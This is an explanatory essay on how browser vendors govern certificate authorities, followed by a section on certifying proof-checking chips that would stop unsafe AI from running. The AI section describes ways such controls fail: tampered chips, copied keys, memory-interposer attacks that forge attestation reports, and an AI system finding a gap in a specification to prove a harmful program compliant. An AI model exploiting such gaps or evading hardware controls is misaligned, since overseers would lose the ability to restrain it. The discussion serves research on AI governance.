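India's IT ministry formed a team to investigate but described the effects on Indian websites and applications as brief and limited, according to EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra’s Weak Certificate Keys* (2026). CERT-In added that the country's regulated digital signature services were unaffected. Two complaints are too few to contradict the ministry, but the ministry made its statement within two days of the announcement, before many customers could have replaced their certificates. The statement also concerned disruption, which is a poor measure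 of the flaw's seriousness because the flaw let anyone impersonate any website.

On 22 October eMudhra announced that it would stop selling website certificates. Its chairman, V. Srinivasan, blamed competition from free certificates and the rising cost of compliance and data sovereignty. Customers' demand for data sovereignty had also led to the export rehearsal. He complained that social media had brought scrutiny "out of proportion" to the unit's place in the company. eMudhra's shares had fallen 40% in two days.

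After the announcement, the browser makers still had questions about eMudhra's other keys. The company defended its handling of the case, and Google replied that public scrutiny did not excuse late answers, according to The Dispute Index's *eMudhra certificate compromise response dispute* (2026). Mozilla shared Google's concerns. eMudhra later apologised for the flaw and promised an independent review.

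Google then acted against eMudhra's other root, G1, although nobody had found a guessable key under it. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) set a cut-off at the end of 16 November, based on log timestamps as with Entrust. Google said eMudhra's answers did not "convincingly prove" that the danger was limited to the known weak keys.

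The notice gives two version numbers for the change. It says the rule applies to Chrome 153 and higher, but also that Google timed it to coincide with the release of Chrome 158 on 17 November. Both could be correct if 153 is the oldest version that enforces the rule, but the notice does not say so, and one number may be a mistake. The date matters more to website owners, because Google can update Chrome's root list without releasing a new version of the browser.

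Google's doubts about the other keys soon looked reasonable. On 7 November eMudhra revoked eight more intermediate certificates, which used a different type of key, RSA. Krčmář reports in *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů* that the company could not document that it had handled their private keys safely. On 10 November eMudhra filed a report on these certificates. Mozilla adopted Google's cut-off date for the G1 root, and Microsoft scheduled its Edge browser to stop trusting that root on the same day.

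The cause of the original eight weak keys is still not fully explained. eMudhra had not filed a formal incident report on them by 1 November, and Mozilla's case was still open on 10 November. The company appointed KPMG as outside reviewer at the end of October (webindia123, *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident*, 2026), but no findings seem to have been published. A full account would help other CAs that move keys between data centres, since they may be using similar scripts.

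## The power of four browser and operating-system vendors

In November 2026, Google rejected new certificates under eMudhra's second root without needing anyone's permission. On 3 December it went much further and announced that Chrome would stop trusting a common type of CA key that about a quarter of the web's certificates depended on. It gave website owners 102 days to prepare.

Some governments have tried to limit this power or get around it. The European Union passed a law on which certificates browsers must recognise, and Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a root certificate that would allow their traffic to be intercepted. Russia created a national root after foreign CAs stopped serving many of its websites.

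### How few organisations decide

A CA that sells to the public needs to be in all four main root stores, so each vendor has a veto. Google's matters most, because Chrome accounts for roughly two-thirds of web browsing by most counts. Firefox's share is only a few percent, but most Linux distributions, the download tool curl and many Python programs use copies of Mozilla's list. Anyone can copy the list without telling Mozilla, so nobody knows exactly how many programs and systems use it.

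Under this arrangement, the web's security depends on the least careful CA. The strictest large vendor sets the rules CAs follow, as Apple did in 2020 when it limited certificate lifetimes to 398 days.

Issuance is concentrated too. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) counted 43 organisations in Chrome's root program. Its figures imply that one intermediate belonging to Google's CA, Google Trust Services, had signed about 15% of all unexpired website certificates. Only Let's Encrypt is a larger CA. Microsoft also runs both a CA and a root program, so two of the four vendors judge competitors of their own CAs.

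### Europe's Article 45

The European Union's eIDAS regulation of 2014 created qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs). A QWAC names the company or person behind a website, and only a CA approved by a national supervisor may issue one. Browsers gave QWACs no special treatment and accepted them only from issuers that also met the root programs' rules.

In 2021 the European Commission proposed to change this. Article 45 of its draft required browsers to recognise QWACs and to display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way. A later version barred anyone from imposing mandatory requirements on these certificates beyond those in the regulation.

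Suppose a supervisor in one member state approves a CA, and Mozilla then discovers that the CA doesn't check who controls a domain. Under that version, Mozilla arguably could not have removed the CA while the supervisor still approved it. One careless or hostile government could have exposed users in every other country, because a trusted CA can normally issue certificates for any website.

Mozilla campaigned against the draft, and in November 2023 hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against it. They warned that it would let governments intercept encrypted traffic. They also objected that browsers would have to wait for European standards to change before raising their security requirements.

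The Commission and European CAs argued that people should be able to see who is behind a website, which a domain-validated certificate cannot show. They pointed out that supervisors accountable under EU law already checked the issuers. They also disliked that a few companies, all American, could decide whether a European CA had a business.

The complaint about American control is fair, but identifying a site's owner did not require such a broad duty. A browser can display the owner's name without relying on the same CA to secure the connection.

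The final law, Regulation 2024/1183, allows this separation. It has been in force since May 2024 and still requires browsers to recognise QWACs and display the identity information they contain. But according to its preamble, this duty does not affect browser makers' freedom to secure connections and check domains as they think best.

A browser can therefore make two checks. It first traces the site's ordinary certificate to a root in the browser's own store, as before. It then reads the owner's name from a separate QWAC tied to that certificate. If the CA that issued the QWAC makes a mistake, the browser may show the wrong company name, but the mistake doesn't give an eavesdropper a certificate that could be used to intercept the connection.

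The law also lets a browser vendor stop recognising a QWAC, but only if the vendor has substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity relating to an identified certificate or set of certificates. The vendor must notify the Commission and the national supervisor in writing. The supervisor investigates and, if it decides that the certificate should stay qualified, asks the vendor to end its measures.

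DigiNotar would easily have met this test. DarkMatter might not have, because Mozilla had no evidence against any particular certificate. Entrust's faults were real but mostly harmless, so a supervisor could have sided with it. Browser makers could still refuse to trust such CAs for securing connections, but that freedom rests largely on the preamble, which guides courts in interpreting a European law but is not binding.

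### National roots in Kazakhstan and Russia

Kazakhstan tried to bypass the root stores. In July 2019, internet providers told users in the capital to install a government root certificate on their devices. The providers could then read the traffic as a company's interception device does. Researchers found that the system targeted 37 domains, mainly social media and communication services.

Apple, Google and Mozilla responded in August by blocking the root, so their browsers rejected it even where the user had installed it. The government tried again with a new root in December 2020. The three companies blocked that one too, as did Microsoft.

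Browsers normally accept a root that the user or an employer has added, so in this case the vendors overruled their users. This was justified, because people had installed the root under pressure and would have lost access to the sites without it. But it also means that a root added by a user works only as long as the vendor allows it.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, sanctions led foreign CAs to stop serving many Russian customers, whose certificates would soon expire. Russia's digital ministry set up a national root and offered free replacements. The four main vendors did not add the root to their stores, but Yandex, a Russian company, accepted it in its own browser. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, later moved its websites to the new certificates.

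A Russian who installed the root to reach her bank took on a much larger risk, because the ministry's CA could also sign a certificate for a foreign email service, and the state could use it to impersonate that service if it controlled her connection. The major vendors were right not to expose everyone else to that risk. They could in principle have admitted the root only for Russian domain endings, as Mozilla did for Turkey's government CA, but that would not have protected Russian users.

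### Google's decision on P-256

P-256 is a smaller relative of P-384, the elliptic curve that eMudhra used for its guessable keys. P-256 is very common, and a properly made P-256 key is not guessable. Hurst, who founded Google Trust Services, explains that the CA chose P-256 because its signatures are smaller and quicker to check. Experts expected a powerful quantum computer to defeat both curves at about the same time, so the larger one seemed to offer little extra protection.

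Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate chain includes a CA with a P-256 key. The rule covers roots, intermediates and cross-signatures, but not a website's own key. This exemption matters because slightly more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026).

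For example, a shop with a P-256 key under a P-384 intermediate and root doesn't need to do anything for this deadline. A shop with an RSA key under a P-256 intermediate needs a new certificate, even though its own key type is unaffected.

Google's stated reason was "increased urgency" in the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Google had already set a 2029 target for that move. *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the two risks behind the target: attackers can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, and a quantum computer could eventually forge signatures.

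Neither risk explains why Google chose P-256 or allowed only 102 days. The day before, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and American agencies had said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use. They named no algorithm. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that P-256 was broken. "Broken" here means weaker than designed, not necessarily that attackers could exploit the weakness. Schneier admitted he did not know the details.

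Martin also suggests that Google may simply have been following NSA guidance. The replacement certificates Google recommended follow an older NSA standard that has never allowed P-256. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi told Reuters that nothing in the announcements suggested the browser makers believed a practical attack on P-256 existed.

### Who has to move, and how the others responded

Hurst found 340 CA certificates with P-256 keys, three of them roots. These certificates belong to eight of the 43 CAs in Chrome's program, and about 23% of unexpired website certificates depend on them. Google estimated that share at about a quarter. The table shows how many intermediates each CA has on P-256 and on larger curves.

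| CA | P-256 intermediates | Intermediates on larger curves | Share of all unexpired certificates affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Trust Services | 9 | 0 | 15.2% |
| Sectigo | 248 | 30 | 5.8% |
| SSL.com | 4 | 48 | 2.0% |
| Microsec, Amazon, DigiCert, OISTE and iTrusChina | 76 | 90 | under 0.1% together |

The number of intermediates a CA has is a poor measure of the work involved. Sectigo has 248, partly because CAs create separate intermediates in the names of their customers and partners, while Google's nine had signed far more certificates. SSL.com can switch its customers to the many intermediates it already has on larger curves, but Google Trust Services had none on those curves.

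When Google phased out Entrust, Chrome kept accepting Entrust's existing certificates until they expired. This time, Chrome will reject affected certificates after the deadline regardless of when they were issued. The harsher rule should cause little extra disruption, because more than 99% of them will expire before then, according to *Chrome sperrt ab März Zertifikate mit P-256-CA* (Cornelißen, 2026). The main danger is that a site's software will automatically renew under the same CA and receive another certificate that Chrome will reject. Short certificate lifetimes have made it much easier for a browser maker to make a change across the web in a few months.

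Microsoft followed within a day. Cornelißen reports that Microsoft will stop trusting P-256 roots in Windows from 23 February 2027 and in its Edge browser from 15 March. Mozilla also wants to move away from P-256 but set no deadline, preferring to talk to the affected CAs first. Mozilla told Reuters that it had no inside information about the discoveries.

Let's Encrypt had nothing to replace. Its *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026), published in response to the NSA's warning, notes that Let's Encrypt's elliptic-curve roots and intermediates already use 384-bit keys.

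The CA/Browser Forum could not have acted this fast, because it has voting and patent review periods. Acting fast is useful if the danger is real, and moving a CA to a stronger key requires little of most website owners. But outsiders cannot yet judge whether the deadline was necessary, or whether P-384 is much safer. AsiaOne reports that the NSA, OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when asked whether the problem concerned P-256 in particular or elliptic curves in general.

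### When the rule-maker is also a CA

Google runs both Chrome and a CA, which is a conflict of interest, but Chrome's plan to end trust in P-256 CA keys is reassuring because it affects Google's own CA most. Google Trust Services had to suspend issuance from elliptic-curve intermediates while it prepared new ones, according to CircleID's *Chrome Plans to End Trust in P-256 CA Keys in March 2027*. It kept issuing RSA certificates. If it had known of the plan well in advance, it would probably have had the replacements ready.

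One decision against its own interest doesn't prove that Google always treats its own CA like any other. In 2017 it exempted its own intermediate from the Symantec removal, for sound reasons that also suited Google. The better protection is that Google's CA, Google Trust Services, must also satisfy the root programs of Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, any of which could refuse its certificates if Chrome tolerated bad practice there. Mozilla lists changes to Google's roots in public alongside those of other CAs. *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*, for example, covered both Google's and Amazon's roots.

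The other programs offer much less protection to a competitor that Google treats too harshly. A CA that Chrome rejects gains little from Mozilla's continued trust, because most of its customers' visitors use Chrome.

### Two roots, for websites only

Chrome's routine rules also determine how CAs organise their business. From 15 September 2027, each CA may have only two active website roots in Chrome's store, according to GeoCerts' *Change Log*. The limit leaves CAs with fewer powerful keys to protect. DigiCert prepared by moving its default issuance to two newer roots on 12 November 2026, four weeks later than first planned. GeoCerts, which sells DigiCert's certificates, lets customers choose an older chain if they need one.

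The Chrome Root Program also wants each root in its store to be used only for websites. CAs have traditionally used the same roots for email, electronic signatures and employees' smartcards, and the rules for those uses can conflict with the rules for websites. The program expects to finish removing these multi-purpose roots by the end of 2027.

The Spanish CA Firmaprofesional lost its place in Chrome's store this way. In July 2026 Google told the company that several intermediate certificates under its root were not set up exclusively for websites. Firmaprofesional found one more, and none of the seven had ever issued a website certificate. In *Firmaprofesional*, on Mozilla's bug tracker, clopez (2026) wrote for the company that it would accept the phase-out and ask the other root programs to remove the root too. Firmaprofesional now gets its website certificates from DigiCert.

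Firmaprofesional had plenty of warning. It did not answer Chrome's requests for comments in 2024 and 2025, and it twice confirmed that it intended to comply. Google's rule is sensible, because a root that serves only websites is easier to replace. But the outcome supports the European complaint about dependence on American companies, because a Spanish CA closed its website certificate service and now relies on a large American competitor.

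Chrome's policy affects connections that involve no browser. Some servers use their website certificate to identify themselves when they connect to another server, which requires a permission called client authentication. SwissSign's *New deadlines* (2026) explains that the policy restricts this permission in intermediate certificates from June 2026 and in website certificates from March 2027. In *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025), Let's Encrypt told customers who depended on client authentication that it would stop including the permission in its certificates.

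In NANOG's *Massive change in Public Cert behaviour coming soon* (2025), a thread on a mailing list for network operators, one contributor called the change a "unilateral policy decision by Google". He doubted that Google could realistically drop Let's Encrypt, which he said served about two-thirds of websites, but he thought Let's Encrypt would not take the risk. He seems to be right. Let's Encrypt's size might protect it from removal, but it has much more to lose from a dispute than from dropping a feature that few of its customers use.

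### What can restrain a root program

The best argument for leaving these decisions to vendors is that users hold them responsible for the result. Chrome users exposed by a false certificate will blame Google, and they can switch to another browser. Vendors also act fast. Chrome and Firefox blocked eMudhra's weak keys within a few hours, and no regulator could have investigated the keys in that time.

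Nobody elected the vendors, and they answer to their users rather than to the websites and CAs burdened by their rules. A CA removed from Chrome has no independent body to appeal to, and even Mozilla's appeal committee consists of Mozilla's own people. Users' ability to switch browsers also does little to hold vendors accountable, since hardly anyone chooses a browser for its root store.

Public comment has changed some rules. Google proposed to limit a root's time in its store to seven years, but extended this to 15 after hearing from CAs and studying how widely devices recognised new roots. In March 2026, changes to root programs' timelines allowed Let's Encrypt to keep client authentication for existing users until July, eight weeks longer than planned. In both cases vendors changed the timing but kept the policy. Comment also does little once a vendor has announced a deadline, as with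 P-256.

Organisations can avoid some rules by running a private CA for their own machines. Chrome's P-256 rule, for example, exempts roots that an organisation has added itself. This works for internal systems, but the operator of a public website cannot ask every visitor to install a root.

Competition law might restrain a vendor that favours its own CA. DarkMatter tried to use it against Mozilla and failed, but a CA would have a stronger case if it could show that Google had removed it for faults that Google tolerated in its own CA. That comparison would be possible only if Google published detailed reasons for its removals.

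Courts can act quickly, as they did in a 2024 case involving DigiCert, but a quick order may make matters worse. A judge who ordered Google to keep trusting a CA in Chrome could expose every Chrome user to an attack while the case continued.

The European law rightly lets a browser vendor act first and explain itself to a public authority afterwards. Its weakness is that the authority can then ask the vendor to restore recognition. A safer arrangement would let an independent reviewer publish its findings and award compensation to a CA that a vendor had removed unfairly, but not order browsers to trust it again. Compensation could make up for much of the business the CA lost, but it could not undo the interception of a dissident's email if browsers were made to trust an unsafe CA.

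## Certifying proof-checking hardware for AI

Browser vendors evaluate certificate authorities independently, but makers of secure chips mostly vouch for their own products. This would matter if governments relied on proof-checking hardware to keep unsafe AI systems from running. Anyone could recheck the safety proof that such a chip requires, but someone would still have to confirm that the chip checks it. Researchers have not settled who that should be.

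### What researchers have proposed

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but is quick and simple to check. They cite a proof checker only 300 lines long. However clever an AI is, it cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program and the proof that it is safe, as long as the AI does not also write the checker.

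They call devices that provably meet a formal specification "provably compliant hardware". An example is a graphics processor (GPU) that runs only programs with a valid proof. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that lets a drone, a factory or a DNA synthesiser act only after checking compliance with a specification. A "provable meta-contract" controls how people may change a contract's rules, for instance by a vote.

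Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before it can sell a drug. Society would agree on the safety standards, and every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to build chips that enforce them. They call for global industry standards and "provably protected manufacturing" but don't say who would certify that a particular chip meets the standards or who would oversee the factories.

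*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a wider family of approaches, each with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier produces the guarantee. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so a correct proof can still mislead people if the world model omits something important.

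The most detailed hardware proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, described in three 2025 reports for the British research agency ARIA. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes putting an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors everything entering or leaving the chip. This processor can sign claims about what the chip has done and, if its owners or governments want, block work that breaks a set of rules.

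David Dalrymple's original idea was for devices that would enforce internationally agreed rules without reporting anything to anyone. He and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot detect a user's malicious intent, and nobody could justify completely trusting a device that had not been widely used. Some FlexHEG devices might therefore verify only simpler claims, such as how much computing went into training a model. These devices would need a certifier just as much as chips that check full safety proofs.

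### One run, from proof to permission

Take a delivery drone whose specification says that its controller may never request a speed above 100 kilometres an hour. An AI system that nobody fully understands proposes a speed, x, and a short program passes on whichever is smaller, x or 100. The operator sends the program to the chip with this proof:

1. The program's output is min(x, 100), by the program's definition.
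2. For any numbers a and b, min(a, b) ≤ b, by an accepted rule of arithmetic.
3. Therefore the output is at most 100.

The chip first checks that the specification carries the right signatures. Its checker then goes through the proof line by line. Each line must come from the program's definition, state an accepted rule or follow from earlier lines, and the last line must match the specification. The chip runs the program if every line passes and refuses otherwise. Afterwards it can sign a report that it ran this program under this specification, and a remote regulator can check the signature with the chip's public key.

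A regulator who has the program, the specification and the proof can repeat the check on her own computer, with a checker from a different supplier if she likes, so nobody has to vouch for the proof. But the proof covers only the number that the program sends to the motors. Whether the drone really stays below 100 in a strong tailwind depends on the world model.

The chip combines the roles of a browser and a website. It relies on other people's signatures when it accepts a specification, as a browser does when it accepts a certificate. When it reports what it has run, it presents a key for others to trust, as a website does.

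### What a certifier would have to sign

A certifier would have to confirm that the chip matches its published design, because a factory could build a chip that checks proofs correctly until it receives a secret signal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single inspection technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could alter individual transistors or substitute a different piece of silicon inside the package, and no software update could undo either change.

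Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and imaging some of them in detail. If an attacker slips n altered chips into production, and the inspectors recognise every altered chip they sample, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.999^n

Inspecting a random 0.1% of chips gives a 63% chance of catching at least one if 1,000 have been altered, but only 9.5% if 100 have been altered and 0.1% if just one has. To have a 95% chance of catching a batch of 100, inspectors would have to examine about 3% of all chips. Sampling therefore works well against large-scale cheating but poorly against an attacker who needs only one altered chip. Aarne and Petrie note that one may be enough to steal a powerful AI model.

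The certifier would also have to confirm that the chip's private key is unpredictable and that nobody else has a copy, because a copy would let its holder sign reports of checks that never took place. Inspecting the public key cannot show whether copies exist, so someone trustworthy has to watch the factory create and install the private keys. Petrie and colleagues want the device to wipe its key if anyone tampers with the enclosure, but this does not help if someone has already copied the key.

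Finally, somebody has to approve the specification. If an attacker replaced 100 with 1,000 in the drone's specification, the chip would accept a valid proof of dangerous behaviour. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that a chip accept new rules only if at least k of n named parties have signed them. Any k parties can then impose a change, and any n − k + 1 can block one. With n = 5 and k = 4, a single corrupt party can neither impose a change nor block one, but two can block an urgent repair. With k = 5, one party can block it.

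Different organisations can sign the three statements. Inspecting factories, recording keys and approving safety rules take different skills, and states may trust a body to inspect a factory but never allow it to write their rules.

### How chip makers certify their own devices

Chip makers already sign statements about their products. Many processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a procedure called remote attestation, the processor sends a distant customer a signed report on the software running there. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the customer makes three checks:

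- The signature is valid under the chip maker's chain of certificates.
- The software's fingerprint matches one the customer trusts.
- The report is fresh, which the customer can tell from a one-time number in it.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the chain works like a website's but ends in the chip maker's own root. Intel and AMD each certify their own processors this way. Nvidia fuses keys into its H100, a widely used AI chip, during manufacture, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Petrie and Aarne add that Nvidia supports attestation checks on systems with no internet connection, where a stored table of device keys replaces the online query. *TrustMee* (2026) cites separate attestation formats for Intel, AMD and Arm.

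One company therefore designs the chip, certifies its key and decides when to revoke it. No equivalent of a root program judges whether Intel should remain the signer for its own chips. A customer who loses confidence in Intel can stop accepting its chips but cannot simply choose another root for them.

An attestation report also establishes less than a proof-checking chip would. It shows that a genuine processor loaded particular software, but the customer still has to decide whether that software is safe.

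*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) concludes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", because the customer must now trust the signatures of the chip's maker. Sakurai notes that the maker knows either the key that signs a chip's reports or the secret from which the chip derives it. A website's CA normally doesn't have the site's private key. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could produce valid attestations for a fake device, possibly without anyone noticing.

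### Who might certify proof-checking chips

Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find an organisation that every major power would trust to inspect AI developers, so they want the FlexHEG device itself to serve as the neutral third party. This would make inspection less intrusive, but the major powers would still have to agree on who certifies the device.

Aarne and Petrie give the fullest answer. They expect states would eventually need an international body to standardise the design, oversee production and keep a registry of chips, factories and data centres. Each major bloc might keep a representative in every factory, and someone other than the manufacturer would test the chips. They leave open whether the body's own staff would supervise, each major state would do so separately, or both.

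They also suggest designs that need less agreement. Two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. A backdoor in one processor would then not be enough to bypass the rules. But the blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted, perhaps one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. A faulty or malicious processor could also stop the chip from working.

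Petrie and Aarne propose that every party monitoring the factory publish its own table of the keys it saw installed. If Britain's table lists a chip that China's does not, anyone can notice and ask why. This is probably the easiest of their ideas to adopt, because it requires no common authority. But it would not reveal whether someone had secretly copied a key that every observer had recorded.

Work from 2026 clarifies the problem but does not settle it. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models how people could jointly govern AI agents, says that whoever controls the key that signs operating licences is the real governing authority. It lists a group of representatives, a regulator and an escrow agent as possible keyholders. Ansari lists how to choose signatories as an open question for systems in which several parties must approve a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only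 the technical mechanisms of an international AI agreement and treats the enforcing institution as a separate part.

### Websites and chips compared

The table compares website certificates with attestation as it works today and with the joint schemes that researchers propose.

| Question | Website certificates | Proof-checking chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who relies on the signature? | Anyone who visits the site | Regulators, other states and other chips |
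| How many signers are there? | Dozens of CAs, most of which can sign for any site | Today, one per chip maker, for its own chips; in future, perhaps several states acting jointly |
| How do trust lists change? | Through browser updates, often within a day | Regulators can edit their own lists; chips need approved firmware, and some keys may be impossible to change |
| Can the public see misuse? | Usually, because major browsers require public logging | Perhaps not, since a maker could secretly certify a false device |
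| Who can remove a signer? | Each browser vendor, for its own users | Today, each customer, by refusing that maker's chips; under joint approval, as many parties as the rules require |
| What does removal break? | Websites, until they install new certificates | Every chip that depends on the signer, possibly until its owner replaces it |

A signer that certifies chips' keys is easier to remove than one that approves specifications, because regulators keep their own lists of certifiers, while the list of approvers is inside every chip. If regulators lose confidence in the organisation that certified a chip's key, they can delete that organisation from their lists, and another can certify the same key if the chip itself is sound.

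Some designs would make that list permanent. Ansari describes an off-switch whose public keys the manufacturer hardwires into read-only memory. If someone steals the matching private key, nobody can replace the public key in chips already sold. Similarly, if a cryptographic method built into a chip's circuits becomes unsafe, the chip may need replacing. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that older AI chips remain useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation appears. Many programs outside browsers already run with outdated root lists, but their owners can update those lists.

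Unlike a false website certificate, which endangers visitors to the sites it names, a false statement that a chip design is sound covers every chip built to that design. If a maker has sold 500,000 of these chips, regulators must either reject them all, though most belong to honest owners, or keep accepting reports that may be forged.

### When the owner or a state wants to cheat

A bank has good reason to guard its private key, because it wants its customers' browsers to reject impostors. The owner of an AI chip, however, may want to bypass the proof checker, and she has the chip in her building for years.

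In two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, an attacker with physical access to a computer puts a small device between its memory modules and their slots. The processor encrypts the memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, which the attacker can exploit to extract secrets. On Intel's systems, according to Sakurai, the attacker can steal the key that signs attestation reports and then forge reports. Preventing this requires new hardware.

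Sakurai's remedy is a second certificate, in which the organisation that runs a machine confirms that it holds the chip. A customer checks both this certificate and the chip maker's, which adds about five milliseconds. The organisation can revoke its certificate without waiting for the chip maker. This stops an outsider from passing off a machine in a garage as one in a guarded data centre. It doesn't help if the suspect is the data centre's operator, as might often be the case under an agreement to restrain AI developers.

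Owners can also refuse updates, so Petrie and Aarne would make each chip stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. Each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Website certificates also have short lifetimes, but an expired certificate only produces a browser warning, while expired licences could shut down a country's AI chips. Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for one organisation to hold such power.

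The AI system could also be an adversary. It might find a gap in the specification and supply a valid proof for a program that does harm the specification's human approvers never thought to forbid. Certifying the chip would not prevent this, because the chip would be working as designed.

States complicate matters further because they would both approve the rules and have to obey them. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way to disable the rules on many chips and then refuses to sign the repair. A browser vendor, by contrast, can remove a CA without its consent. An agreement between states could give each party a veto over the rules, and some states might not join without that veto.

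### Whether the web is a useful model

The comparison may mislead on the central point of how failures add up. Each additional CA adds risk for the whole web, but a chip maker signs only for its own chips, and a joint scheme can require several signatures. Imagine five approvers, each with a 1% chance a year of wrongly approving a dangerous specification. If any of them could approve it alone, the yearly chance of at least one failure would be:

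1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

If three had to sign, the chance that three or more failed in the same year would be about one in 100,000, assuming they fail independently. They might not if they all relied on the same analysis software or gave in to pressure from the same government, but a joint scheme would probably still be much safer than one in which each signer could certify alone.

Chip production is also concentrated enough for inspectors to visit the factories. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants able to make advanced chips in 2023, and argues that, as with nuclear inspections, cheating need not be impossible as long as inspectors are likely to notice it. Petrie and Aarne point to another possible model, FIPS 140, an American standard for testing the security of cryptographic devices. Only four devices held its highest rating when they wrote, and it was unclear how well those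 would withstand an attack by a state.

States might manage without a processor that both sides trust. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, devices on a data centre's network cables record fingerprints of all the data going in and out. Passive optical splitters let the operator and the inspector watch the same signals, so neither has to trust the other's electronics. The inspector later demands the original data behind a random selection of fingerprints. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing it.

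This is a serious alternative for detecting violations, but it does not replace a chip that blocks a dangerous program in advance. It also depends on physical surveillance to rule out hidden connections. The inspector needs a separate facility to test the data without reading the operator's secrets, and somebody would have to vouch for that facility.

The analogy is strongest where chips from different makers accept one another's certificates. Petrie and colleagues want developers to be able to encrypt a powerful model so that only other approved devices can open it. If one maker certifies a false device, that device could receive a model trained on another maker's sound chips and release it to anyone. Any accepted certifier could therefore put every model at risk, just as any CA in a root store can put almost every website at risk. Developers could reduce the danger by listing the individual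 chips that may open a model, but they would then have to update the list whenever a data centre replaced its hardware.
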